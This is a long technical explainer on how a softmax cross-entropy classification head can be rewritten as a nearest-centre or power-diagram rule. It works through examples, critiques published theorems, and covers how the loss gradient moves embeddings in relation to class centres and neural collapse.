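# How softmax cross-entropy reduces to a nearest-class-centre rule, and how that links to neural collapse

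## Embeddings, softmax, cross-entropy and class means

A softmax classifier is the usual final stage of a neural network that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into kinds of animal. For each category, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and adds a constant, then converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Although it doesn't measure distances, it can behave exactly like a classifier that keeps one representative point per category and assigns each input to the nearest point. When does this happen, and why does training push those points towards the average of the numbers the classifier receives for each category?

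### From an input to a loss

A classification network has two parts. All the layers except the last turn an input x into a vector z of d numbers, the embedding of x, which many papers call a last-layer feature or activation. The last layer is the linear head. For each of the C classes it holds a weight vector w_c, also of length d, and a single number b_c, the bias. The score of class c is

ℓ_c = w_c·z + b_c

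where w_c·z is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. These scores are the logits, and the network's answer is the class with the largest one. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, use the same division into a feature function and a linear classifier. All of the network's nonlinear computation happens before the head.

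Training normally changes the embeddings and the head together. In *Occam's model*, a paper on choosing a pretrained network for a new task, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) point out that small changes to the embeddings can have a large effect on accuracy. The accuracy of a new head fitted to frozen embeddings is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy that full training would reach.

The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

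p_c = exp(ℓ_c) / Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

An example in *Softmax Regression*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, has logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. Dividing each by their sum, 13.09, gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The exponential function is increasing, so the class with the largest logit always has the largest probability.

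Adding the same number t to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Each exponential becomes exp(ℓ_c + t) = exp(t)·exp(ℓ_c), and the factor exp(t) cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. Logits of 11.0, 12.2 and 10.3 give the same 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. This property is called shift invariance, and it means that only differences between logits matter. Each difference is the log of a probability ratio, ℓ_a − ℓ_b = log(p_a / p_b). The chicken logit exceeds the cat logit by 1.2, so chicken is exp(1.2) ≈ 3.3 times as probable as cat.

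The number t must be the same for every class, but it may differ between inputs. Adding the same vector v to all of a head's weight vectors therefore changes no prediction, because every logit rises by v·z, which depends on the input but not on the class. So the predictions determine the differences between the weight vectors (provided the embeddings vary in every direction) but not their overall position. This freedom makes it possible to express the predictions in terms of distances to centres.

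Training needs a number that measures how bad a prediction is. For classification that number is usually the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities and the label. The label is one-hot, meaning a list of C numbers with a 1 at the correct class y and a 0 everywhere else. Cross-entropy in general is −Σ_c q_c log p_c for a target distribution q. With a one-hot target every term but one vanishes, and the loss on the example is −log p_y. Substituting the softmax formula and dividing through by exp(ℓ_y) gives the form in which Beggas (2026), in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, writes it:

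−log p_y = log(1 + Σ_{c≠y} exp(ℓ_c − ℓ_y))

Each competing (incorrect) class contributes one term to the sum, and that term depends only on how far the class's logit lies above or below the correct logit. If the image in the textbook example shows a chicken, the gaps are −1.2 for cat and −1.9 for dog, the sum is 0.30 + 0.15, and the loss is log 1.45, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the gaps are 0.7 for cat and 1.9 for chicken, and the loss is about 2.3.

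The exponentials are never zero, so the loss is positive for any finite logits, even when the prediction is confident and correct. Once a head classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its weights and biases doubles every gap between logits and lowers the loss on every example, without moving the boundaries between classes. Training with cross-entropy therefore continues to change a network long after it stops making errors on the training set.

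### The nearest-class-mean rule

The other classifier needs no weights. Take the training embeddings of class c, N_c of them, and average them:

m_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{i: y_i = c} z_i

This average is the class mean, or centroid. The nearest-class-mean rule assigns a new embedding z to the class whose mean is closest in Euclidean distance. Its main advantage is that adding a class only requires averaging the embeddings of its examples and storing the resulting mean.

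Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues (2013), in *Distance-Based Image Classification*, tested the nearest-class-mean rule on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes and found it roughly level with linear support vector machines, then a leading method for the task. They first learned a linear projection of the image features that brought images closer to their own class mean than to the others. The rule is much less useful without a suitable measure of distance. A recent use, closer to the setting of a trained network, is *MAUPITI* (2026), a design for a small infrared sensor that removes the head from a convolutional network and stores one mean embedding per class. The device can then learn from new examples by updating the means, which takes a few hundred operations beyond computing the embedding.

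Suppose class A has two-dimensional training embeddings at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 3), and class B has them at (4, 2), (6, 2) and (5, 5). The class means are m_A = (1, 1) and m_B = (5, 3). A new embedding at (2, 3) has squared distance 1 + 4 = 5 from m_A and 9 + 0 = 9 from m_B, so the nearest-class-mean rule assigns it to A.

The boundary between the two classes consists of the points at equal distance from both means. Set the squared distances equal and expand them:

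‖z‖² − 2 m_A·z + ‖m_A‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 m_B·z + ‖m_B‖²

The term ‖z‖² is the same on both sides and cancels. What remains rearranges to

(m_B − m_A)·(z − ½(m_A + m_B)) = 0

The midpoint of the two means satisfies this equation, and so does any point reached by moving from it at right angles to m_B − m_A. The boundary is therefore the perpendicular bisector of the line segment joining the means. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general. In the example, the midpoint is (3, 2) and m_B − m_A is (4, 2), so the boundary is the line 2x + y = 8. At the embedding (2, 3), 2x + y = 7, which is less than 8, so the embedding falls on the A side.

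Only dot products and constants remain after the cancellation, which is why Mensink and colleagues describe the rule as a linear classifier. A linear head with weights w_c = m_c and biases b_c = −½‖m_c‖² makes the same decisions. In the example, the weights are (1, 1) and (5, 3) and the biases are −1 and −17. At (2, 3) the logits are 4 and 2, and softmax gives class A a probability of 0.88.

So every nearest-mean classifier is a linear head, but the converse need not hold. For a general head, the boundary between classes a and b is the hyperplane where their logits are equal, (w_a − w_b)·z + (b_a − b_b) = 0. The formula does not require this hyperplane to lie halfway between the two class means.

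### Two things called a centre

Raising the bias of class A from −1 to 1 in the example head shifts the boundary from 2x + y = 8 to the parallel line 2x + y = 9. The head still classifies all six training embeddings correctly, but it no longer matches the nearest-class-mean rule everywhere. The point (3, 2.5) is closer to m_B (squared distance 4.25) than to m_A (6.25), but the head now assigns it to A, with logits of 6.5 for A and 5.5 for B.

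The altered head is still a nearest-point classifier, but it uses different points, such as (1.4, 1.2) and (5.4, 3.2). Its boundary is the perpendicular bisector between these two points, and applying softmax to minus half an embedding's squared distances from them reproduces the head's probabilities exactly. Such points are called implicit centres, written μ_c, and are computed from the head's weights and biases, not by averaging training embeddings. They are not unique here, because sliding both points by the same amount parallel to the boundary, for instance to (0.4, 3.2) and (4.4, 5.2), leaves every probability unchanged. The class means depend only on the embeddings, so they stay at (1, 1) and (5, 3) when the head changes.

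Rescaling separates the implicit centres from the class means even more clearly. Starting from the original head, whose implicit centres can be the class means, doubling every embedding and halving every weight vector leaves the logits, loss and predictions unchanged. The class means are now twice as far apart, but the implicit centres are half as far apart because their spacing depends on the weights. Beggas notes that, in general, different arrangements of embeddings can produce identical logits. A network's output probabilities therefore do not determine whether its implicit centres lie at its class means. Agreement on decisions is a weaker condition, and it still holds in this example because the rescaled boundary runs halfway between the rescaled means.

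The literature uses "centre" for both things and also for the weight vector w_c, as in *Generating Multi-Center Classifier via Conditional Gaussian Distribution* (2024). When Papyan and colleagues write of the nearest class centre, they mean the average of a class's training embeddings, but in most of their measurements "class mean" is short for that average minus m_G, the average over all classes. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, use "centroid" for the points they get by adding one shared vector to every weight vector, so their centroids are implicit centres in the sense used here.

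Hess and colleagues also explain why the embeddings may never come near the implicit centres. Many networks apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, just before the head, so no embedding has a negative coordinate. If an implicit centre has negative coordinates, every embedding stays at least some minimum distance from it. An average of these embeddings has no negative coordinates, so it avoids this problem. Singh and colleagues also expect the centres in the head to differ from the centroids of the data, at least until late in training.

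In *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) took five image models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has 21,841 classes, and scored each image by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and each weight vector, ignoring biases and lengths. Accuracy on the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet test was only 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points lower than with the ordinary head, so the direction of w_c contains most of the information the head uses to identify class c.

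Méndez and colleagues then trained a small network to tell weight vectors from image embeddings, and it was right 99.75% of the time. Raw weight vectors are therefore easy to distinguish from embeddings. This is weaker evidence about implicit centres, because adding the same vector to every weight vector changes no prediction, and a difference in location alone could explain much of the network's accuracy.

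It follows from algebra that any head, trained or untrained, has implicit centres if its weights meet a linear independence condition. Whether those centres align with the class means is an empirical matter. In ordinary training they align only under neural collapse, a set of regularities that Papyan and colleagues observed late in training, and even then the weights match the centred class means only up to a common rescaling. According to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), practical training never reaches exact collapse, so the match is approximate.

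## Rewriting softmax scores as distances to class centres

Turning the scores of a linear head into distances takes one algebraic step, completing the square.

### The identity

Choose any vector v of length d, add it to every weight vector, and call the results μ_c = w_c + v. Since w_c = μ_c − v, the logit of class c is

ℓ_c = μ_c·z − v·z + b_c

The squared distance from the embedding z to the point μ_c expands as

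D_c = ‖z − μ_c‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 μ_c·z + ‖μ_c‖²

Solving for the dot product gives μ_c·z = −½D_c + ½‖z‖² + ½‖μ_c‖². Substituting this into the logit gives

ℓ_c = −½D_c + (b_c + ½‖μ_c‖²) + (½‖z‖² − v·z)

The last bracket does not depend on the class, so it cancels in the softmax. The bracket before it is a constant for class c, the offset a_c. What remains is

p_c = exp(−½D_c + a_c) / Σ_k exp(−½D_k + a_k)

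This formula holds for every linear head and every v, and taking −log p_y expresses the cross-entropy loss in the same terms. The offsets are the only difference from a nearest-centre rule. Because of them, an embedding can be closer to one class's centre but be assigned to another class with a larger offset.

### When the offsets cancel

If every class has the same offset, the factor exp(a_c) cancels as well. The probabilities then depend on the squared distances alone, and the predicted class is the one with the nearest centre. Setting a_c = a_1 and expanding ‖w_c + v‖² gives

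b_c + ½‖w_c‖² + w_c·v + ½‖v‖² = b_1 + ½‖w_1‖² + w_1·v + ½‖v‖²

The term ½‖v‖² is on both sides. The rest rearranges to

(w_c − w_1)·v = b_1 − b_c + ½(‖w_1‖² − ‖w_c‖²) for c = 2, …, C

Every step is reversible, so the offsets are equal exactly when v solves these C − 1 linear equations in its d entries. If the differences w_c − w_1 are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists whatever the biases are. A d-dimensional space holds at most d independent vectors, so this condition requires d ≥ C − 1. The differences can still be dependent when d ≥ C − 1, but if the weights are drawn at random, they are independent with probability one.

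When the differences are dependent, a solution exists only if the right-hand sides are consistent. For a head without biases, the offset is ½‖w_c + v‖², so equal offsets mean that all the weight vectors lie on one sphere centred at −v. For example, four classes in two dimensions with weights (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) lie on the unit circle, so v = 0 works even though d is smaller than C − 1. If (1, 0) is replaced with (2, 0), no circle passes through all four points, so no v works.

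### A worked example

For example, suppose three classes in two dimensions have weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0) and no biases. The equation for class 2 is (−2, 2)·v = 0, so the two entries of v are equal. The equation for class 3 is (−2, 0)·v = 2, so the first entry is −1. So v = (−1, −1), which is minus the centre of the circle through the three weight vectors. The table compares the two ways of scoring the embedding z = (1.5, 0.5).

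| Class | Weight vector | Logit | Implicit centre | Squared distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 3 | (1, −1) | 2.5 | 0.844 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 1 | (−1, 1) | 6.5 | 0.114 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | (−1, −1) | 8.5 | 0.042 |

Multiplying the squared distances by −1/2 gives −1.25, −3.25 and −4.25. Each value is 4.25 less than the corresponding logit, so softmax gives the same probabilities for both sets of scores.

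Without the shift v, the centres would be the weight vectors, with offsets 2, 2 and 0, and the nearest centre could belong to the wrong class. For example, the embedding (0.6, 0) has logits 1.2, 0 and 0, so softmax assigns it to class 1. Its nearest weight vector is (0, 0), which belongs to class 3, but its nearest shifted centre is (1, −1), which belongs to class 1.

An embedding's distances to the implicit centres are a poor guide to its softmax confidence. The embedding (15, 5) is ten times as far from the origin as the first one, and its squared distances to the centres are 232, 272 and 292. It is far from every centre, yet the probability of class 1 is almost exactly 1, because softmax depends on the differences between the squared distances, which are now ten times as large. Hess and colleagues objected to this behaviour and proposed a confidence score that falls with distance from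 the centre.

### A head with no centres

If the weights are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), again without biases, the logits are −z₁, 0 and z₁, where z₁ is the first coordinate of the embedding. The middle class never has the largest logit on its own, because all three logits tie when z₁ = 0 and one of the other two is positive otherwise.

No three distinct centres can reproduce these decisions. Under a nearest-centre rule, the middle class would win for an embedding placed exactly on its centre, because the distance to that centre is zero and the distances to the other two are positive. The equations also have no solution, since the equation for class 2 gives ½ for the first entry of v and the equation for class 3 gives 0. They conflict because the three weight vectors lie on a straight line, and no circle passes through three points on a line.

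More generally, if the head has no biases and w_c is a weighted average of other classes' weight vectors, then ℓ_c is the same weighted average of their logits and can't exceed the largest of them. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) calls a class that can never win "unargmaxable" and looks for such classes in language and translation models. As the title indicates, they are rare. But a head can lack equal-offset centres even if every class wins somewhere, as with the four weight vectors that do not lie on a circle.

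If the middle weight vector is (0, 0.01) instead of (0, 0), the three vectors lie on a very large circle and v is (0, 49.995). The centres are (−1, 49.995), (0, 50.005) and (1, 49.995). They reproduce the probabilities exactly, but they are about 50 units from the origin and within two units of each other. So the existence of implicit centres is not evidence that any embedding lies near one.

### The published theorems

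Hess and colleagues were the first to state the result as a theorem, for heads without biases. They claimed that whenever d ≥ C − 1, there are C centres, all at the same distance from the origin, such that the network assigns each input to the class with the nearest centre. They use the method above, choosing v to make all the lengths equal.

The theorem's condition is too weak. The proof relies only on the number of dimensions to show that v exists, but the head with three weight vectors on a line has d = C − 1 = 2 and no centres. The theorem is correct if it also requires the differences to be linearly independent.

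The printed equations for v also have the wrong sign on the right-hand side. For the worked example, they give v = (1, 1) and centres (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), so the embedding (1.5, 0.5) is nearest to the centre of class 3, the class with the lowest logit. The error does not affect the rest of the argument, which uses only the fact that the lengths are equal.

The paper's title describes softmax classification as k-means clustering, but the theorem supports only part of that comparison. The k-means algorithm alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of the points assigned to it. The theorem covers only the assignment step and does not imply that the centres are averages.

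Singh and colleagues, including Hess, extended the theorem to heads with biases and then to the softmax probabilities themselves. Their theorem about decisions assumes that the C weight vectors are linearly independent, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The worked example still has centres, although one weight vector is zero and the vectors are therefore not independent. Independence is also an awkward condition because adding the same vector to every weight vector can create or destroy it without changing any prediction. This shift does not affect the differences between weight vectors.

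According to their theorem about probabilities, any softmax model, without conditions, has centres for which the probabilities depend only on −½D_c. But the proof uses the v from the theorem about decisions, so it holds only under that theorem's assumption. The head with three weights on a line is a counterexample to the general statement.

Their equation for v also has the wrong sign on the bias. They require w_c·v = b_c − ½‖w_c‖², which makes the offsets 2b_c + ½‖v‖², and these are equal only if all the biases are equal. The proof works if the requirement is instead w_c·v = −b_c − ½‖w_c‖², up to a constant shared by all classes. For example, the two-class head from the nearest-mean example has weights (1, 1) and (5, 3), biases −1 and −17, and the boundary 2x + y = 8. With the correct sign, v = 0 and the centres are the two class means. With the printed sign, v = (−14, 12) and the boundary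 moves to 2x + y = −8, so all six training embeddings are classified as B.

### Unequal offsets and power diagrams

A Voronoi diagram divides space into cells, one for each of a set of points, so that each cell contains the locations closest to its point. A linear head with equal offsets divides the embedding space in this way. For unequal offsets the right object is a power diagram, also known as a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, in which each centre has a weight ν_c and a location z belongs to the class with the smallest value of

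‖z − μ_c‖² − ν_c

Since a head chooses the class with the largest −½D_c + a_c, its cells form a power diagram with weights ν_c = 2a_c. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues derived this in *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) for any unit that outputs the maximum of several linear functions. In their version, the centres are the unshifted weight vectors and the weights are 2b_c + ‖w_c‖², twice the offsets at v = 0. Conversely, a linear head can produce any power diagram, because the cells can be rewritten as a set of linear inequalities (Borgwardt, 2013), which the head implements by using the centres as its weight vectors.

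A positive weight ν_c can be pictured as a circle of radius √ν_c around the centre μ_c. For a point z outside the circle, ‖z − μ_c‖² − ν_c is the squared length of a tangent segment from z to the circle. It is not a true distance, because it is negative inside the circle and can violate the triangle inequality (Nielsen, 2026, *Bregman Power Divergences*). Negative weights cause no difficulty, because adding a large enough constant to every weight makes them all positive without changing any cell.

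Borgwardt's motivating problem illustrates what the weights do. Facilities must serve customers at the lowest total squared distance, but each facility has limits on how many customers it can take. In the best assignment, each facility's customers lie in one cell of a power diagram. A larger weight lets a facility serve customers who are closer to another facility.

For two classes i and j, the boundary consists of the points where

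(μ_j − μ_i)·(z − ½(μ_i + μ_j)) = a_i − a_j

As with class means, the boundary is a flat hyperplane at right angles to the line between the centres, and the offsets only slide it along that line. *SplInterp* (2025), a paper about sparse autoencoders, mistakenly describes the boundaries of power diagrams as curved in a figure caption. When a_i is larger than a_j, the boundary moves from the midpoint towards μ_j by (a_i − a_j)/‖μ_j − μ_i‖. In the two-class head, raising the bias of class A from −1 to 1 moved its boundary by 2/√20, or about 0.45, which matches this formula.

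If the difference between the offsets exceeds half the squared distance between the centres, the boundary moves past μ_j, and the centre of class j lies in the region assigned to class i. The centre can therefore be a poor example of its own class. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the centroids of a deep network's regions also need not lie inside those regions.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Few-Shot Learning as Cluster-Induced Voronoi Diagrams* that a linear head gives an ordinary Voronoi diagram with centres ½w_c if b_c = −¼‖w_c‖² for every class. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the centres can also be shifted by v. The worked example fails the condition, since it has no biases and its weight vectors differ in length, but its cells still form a Voronoi diagram around the shifted centres.

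Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, applied the power diagram to the output layer of a language model, where each token (a word or part of a word) is a class. Their centres are ½w_c and their weights are b_c + ¼‖w_c‖². Most current language models omit the biases, but Ma and Wolfinger argue that the diagram still isn't an ordinary Voronoi diagram because the weight vectors vary in length. The worked example shows that unequal lengths are not enough to establish this. Their conclusion is still right for typical language models, because these have tens of thousands of tokens or more and embeddings of only a few thousand numbers. This gives many more equations than unknowns, so in general no v satisfies them all.

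In that setting the weights also carry information. Ma and Wolfinger looked at tokens related to "Dogs" in Phi-2, a small language model, and found that the weights separated the more general terms from the more specific ones, while distance to the "Dogs" output vector did not do so by itself.

Any power diagram becomes an ordinary nearest-centre rule after the addition of one dimension. Choose a number M at least as large as every 2a_c. Give each embedding an extra coordinate of 0 and each centre an extra coordinate h_c = √(M − 2a_c). The squared distance between them is then

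D_c + h_c² = D_c − 2a_c + M

and M cancels in the softmax. The construction works for every linear head, with no condition on the weights. Balestriero and colleagues illustrate it with centres lifted by their radii, but a literal reading of that description would place heavily weighted centres further from the embeddings, when they should be closer. The height has to decrease as the offset increases.

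For the head with three weights on a line, v = 0 gives offsets ½, 0 and ½. With M = 1, the lifted centres are (−1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The middle class wins at its own lifted centre, but no embedding can reach that point because every embedding has 0 as its third coordinate. Hess and colleagues mention a similar device when they leave out the biases, since adding one input dimension makes an affine function linear.

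### Many sets of centres for one head

The equations for v have a unique solution only when the differences between weight vectors span the whole embedding space. If d is larger than C − 1, some direction is at right angles to all the differences, and moving v along it still satisfies every equation. This shifts all the centres by the same amount, as when the two centres moved parallel to the boundary. A head with 1,000 classes and embeddings of 2,048 numbers has at least 1,049 independent directions of this kind.

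The scale of the centres is also free. For any β > 0, set μ_c = w_c/β + v and weight the distances by β. The same algebra gives

p_c = exp(−½β D_c + a_c) / Σ_k exp(−½β D_k + a_k), with a_c = b_c + ½β‖μ_c‖²

and the condition for equal offsets becomes

(w_c − w_1)·v = b_1 − b_c + (‖w_1‖² − ‖w_c‖²)/(2β)

Setting β = 1 gives the identity at the start. In the worked example, all four descriptions below give the probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 at z = (1.5, 0.5).

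| β | v | Centres | Offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0) | 2, 2, 0 |
| 1 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | (−½, −½) | (½, −½), (−½, ½), (−½, −½) | ½, ½, ½ |

Balestriero and colleagues set β = 1 and v = 0, while Ma and Wolfinger set β = 2 and v = 0. Their centres differ by a factor of two, but the diagrams are the same. The class means can match at most one of these sets of centres, so anyone comparing a head's implicit centres with its class means has to fix β and v first.

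Whether the offsets can be equal sometimes depends on β. Adding a bias of 1 to the middle class in the head with weights (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) leaves no v that solves the equations at β = 1. At β = ½, v = 0 solves them, and the centres are (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0). For a general bias t on the middle class, the equations have a solution only at β = 1/(2t), so t must be positive. If it isn't, the middle class never has the single highest score.

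This freedom limits what a second theorem by Hess and colleagues can say about robustness. Let L be a bound on how much the network stretches distances between inputs when it turns them into embeddings. They show that any change to an input that moves its embedding from z, in class i, to z′, in class j, must have size at least

(‖μ_j − μ_i‖ − ‖z′ − μ_j‖ − ‖z − μ_i‖) / L

They conclude that predictions are fragile when embeddings lie far from their centres. The inequality is correct, but it is only the triangle inequality, so it holds for any two points, not just the centres. Sliding all the centres sideways can make both subtracted distances arbitrarily large without moving any boundary. In the worked example, the shortest route from (1.5, 0.5) into class 2 reaches the boundary at (1, 1). The numerator there is 2.83 − 2 − 1.58 = −0.75, so the lower bound is negative and gives no information.

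A better bound uses the distance to the boundary, which is (D_j − D_i)/(2‖μ_j − μ_i‖) when the centres have equal offsets. In the example, this distance is 4/5.66, or 0.71, so the input must change by at least 0.71/L to reach the boundary. The distance is the same for every valid v and β because it equals the gap between the logits divided by ‖w_j − w_i‖.

### Centres as Gaussian means

There is also a statistical reading of the distance form. Suppose that a fraction π_c of all examples belongs to class c, and that the embeddings of class c follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and variance 1 in every direction, independently. The density at z is proportional to exp(−½D_c). By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given z is

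p_c = π_c exp(−½D_c) / Σ_k π_k exp(−½D_k)

This matches the softmax formula with a_c = log π_c, up to a shared constant. The offset acts as a log prior, which favours more common classes regardless of the embedding. *SplInterp* similarly interprets the weights of a power diagram as priors over regions. If the variance is σ² instead of 1, then β = 1/σ².

The result extends to Gaussians with any covariance matrix Σ, provided all classes share it. The terms quadratic in z are the same for every class and cancel, leaving a linear head with weights w_c = Σ⁻¹m_c, where m_c is the mean of class c, and biases b_c = log π_c − ½ m_c·Σ⁻¹m_c. This is linear discriminant analysis. The corresponding distance is the Mahalanobis distance, under which a given displacement is shorter in directions where the embeddings vary more. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making trained models forget classes, covers the case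 where the class means are equally long and equally spread under this distance. The biases then drop out, and when Σ = σ²I (equal variance in all directions) the optimal classifier is the Euclidean nearest-class-mean rule.

The priors in this reading are not necessarily the class frequencies. In the worked example, v = 0 gives offsets of 2, 2 and 0, and so priors of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. With v = (−1, −1), the same head has three equal priors. Both choices of v give identical probabilities for every embedding. They differ only in where they put the means, and the priors change to match. A different covariance matrix would give other means and priors.

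A softmax head does not imply that the embeddings are Gaussian. If we multiply every class's density by the same positive function of z and rescale each to integrate to 1, the class probabilities are still a softmax of linear scores, and only the biases can change. The embeddings could therefore have a very irregular distribution and still fit a softmax head.

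## How the loss moves an embedding relative to the centres

The distance form also gives the direction in which training would move each embedding. We start with the simplest case, where the head is fixed with equal offsets and one embedding z of class y can move anywhere. Most of the numbers come from the worked example's head, which has implicit centres (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) for classes 1, 2 and 3.

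### The exact loss in distances

With equal offsets, the logit gap ℓ_c − ℓ_y is −½(D_c − D_y), so the loss on one example is

L = log(1 + Σ_{c≠y} exp(−g_c)), where g_c = ½(D_c − D_y)

The number g_c is the margin against class c. It is positive when the embedding is closer to its own class centre than to the centre of class c, and zero on the boundary between the two classes. A class-1 embedding at (1.5, 0.5) has squared distances 2.5, 6.5 and 8.5 to the three centres. Its margins are 2 and 3, and its loss is log(1 + 0.135 + 0.050), or 0.17. If the offsets differ, each margin gains a constant a_y − a_c, but the gradient formula below still holds.

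Only differences between squared distances enter the loss. As in the nearest-class-mean rule, ‖z‖² cancels, which leaves

g_c = (μ_y − μ_c)·(z − ½(μ_y + μ_c))

Each margin is therefore linear in z, although each squared distance is quadratic. In the example, a class-1 embedding with coordinates z₁ and z₂ has margins g_2 = 2z₁ − 2z₂ and g_3 = 2z₁. Because a margin is linear, it does not peak or level off as the embedding passes its own centre.

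### The direction of descent

To find the direction in which the loss falls fastest, differentiate first with respect to each margin. Since exp(−g_c) = p_c/p_y and p_y = 1/(1 + Σ_{c≠y} exp(−g_c)), the derivative of L with respect to g_c is −p_c. The gradient of g_c with respect to z is μ_y − μ_c. Multiplying the two and reversing the sign gives the descent direction, or force for short:

f = Σ_{c≠y} p_c (μ_y − μ_c)

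Each competing class contributes a force on the embedding equal to the vector from its centre to the correct one, multiplied by the probability the model gives that class. At the same distance from the correct centre, a class with probability 0.3 contributes thirty times as much as one with probability 0.01. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the total force is μ_y − Σ_k p_k μ_k, the correct centre minus the probability-weighted average of all the centres.

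Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, split the same gradient into a "pull" (1 − p_y)w_y along the correct class's weight vector and a "push" −Σ_{c≠y} p_c w_c away from the others. The split depends on how one writes the head, although the total doesn't. At z = (1, −1), the original weights of the example head give a pull of (0.27, 0) and a push of (0, −0.03). Using the implicit centres as weights gives a pull of (0.13, −0.13) and a push of (0.13, 0.10). Both pairs add up to (0.27, −0.03), up to rounding.

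### Why the embedding cancels

The position z affects the force only through the probabilities. This is surprising for a loss made of distances, because reducing the distance to a point normally means moving straight towards it.

Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, treats each class's distance as a variable in its own right. The derivative of the loss is then 1 − p_y for the correct class and −p_c for each competing class. In the notation used here, those are the derivatives with respect to ½D_y and ½D_c. The gradient of ½D_c with respect to z is z − μ_c, so the chain rule gives

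f = (1 − p_y)(μ_y − z) + Σ_{c≠y} p_c (z − μ_c)

This expression contains a spring-like attraction to the embedding's own class centre, which grows with distance from it, and a similar repulsion from every other centre. The attraction contributes −(1 − p_y)z. The other classes' probabilities sum to 1 − p_y, so the repulsions together contribute +(1 − p_y)z, and the two z terms cancel.

So the own centre is not a resting place. Put the class-1 embedding exactly on its centre, (1, −1). Its squared distances are 0, 8 and 4, its margins against classes 2 and 3 are 4 and 2, and the competing probabilities are 0.016 and 0.117. The force is

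0.016 × (2, −2) + 0.117 × (2, 0) ≈ (0.27, −0.03)

and one step of that size takes the embedding off its centre, to (1.27, −1.03). The loss falls from 0.143 to 0.086.

### Outward drift

Scaling the embedding (1, −1) up along the line from the origin shows how far this goes.

| Embedding | D₁ (own) | D₂ | D₃ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.10 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.143 |
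| (2, −2) | 2 | 18 | 10 | 0.018 |
| (5, −5) | 32 | 72 | 52 | 0.00005 |

In the last row, the embedding has the lowest loss even though it is nearly six units from its own centre. Its squared distance to that centre has grown, but its squared distances to the other centres have grown faster.

For a head without biases, scaling an embedding multiplies every logit gap by the same factor, so the loss on any correctly classified example falls towards zero as the embedding lengthens. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats both the embeddings and the weights as free variables, with no penalty on either. Once every embedding is correctly classified, scaling up the embeddings and weights keeps lowering the loss, which approaches zero only as their norms go to infinity.

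Gradient descent does move embeddings outwards in this way. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove it for heads without biases. The component of the force along the embedding is

f·z = ℓ_y − Σ_k p_k ℓ_k

which is the correct logit minus the probability-weighted average logit. If the correct logit is the largest, by a gap m over the runner-up, this is at least (1 − p_y)m, so a small step lengthens the embedding. At (1, −1) in the example, f·z is 0.298 and the bound is 0.266. A badly misclassified embedding, whose correct logit is below the average, becomes shorter at first. *Let the Void Be Void* (2025), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, derives a similar radial gradient and warns that even mislabelled or ambiguous examples can grow longer without further regularisation.

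When the head has biases, the origin has no special role, and an embedding can get shorter while its loss falls. In the two-class head with centres (1, 1) and (5, 3), the force on a class-A embedding at (2, 2) points along (−4, −2). It initially moves the embedding closer to the origin and deeper into class A's region.

An embedding need not drift in the direction of its own centre either. Under continuous gradient descent, the limit of very small steps, the class-1 embedding that starts on its centre, (1, −1), reaches about (4.2, −1.3) after 1,000 units of time and about (7.6, −1.5) after a million, where time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Its direction approaches (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the centre's direction. Along (1, 0), the margins against both competitors are equal, and no other direction gives a larger minimum margin per unit of length. The first coordinate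 grows slowly, roughly as ½ log(4t), because the force weakens as the model becomes more confident.

The exception is a class whose region is enclosed on all sides by other regions. Suppose five classes in two dimensions have centres at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) and (0, 0). For the middle class, moving outwards in any direction eventually reaches a competitor's region, so the loss reaches its minimum at a finite point, which by symmetry is the class's own centre. Without that symmetry, the minimum can lie elsewhere. For example, moving the first centre from (2, 0) to (4, 0) shifts the minimum to about (0.88, 0). A region can be enclosed only if the differences between weight vectors are linearly dependent. If they are independent, every class has a direction in which all its margins grow without limit.

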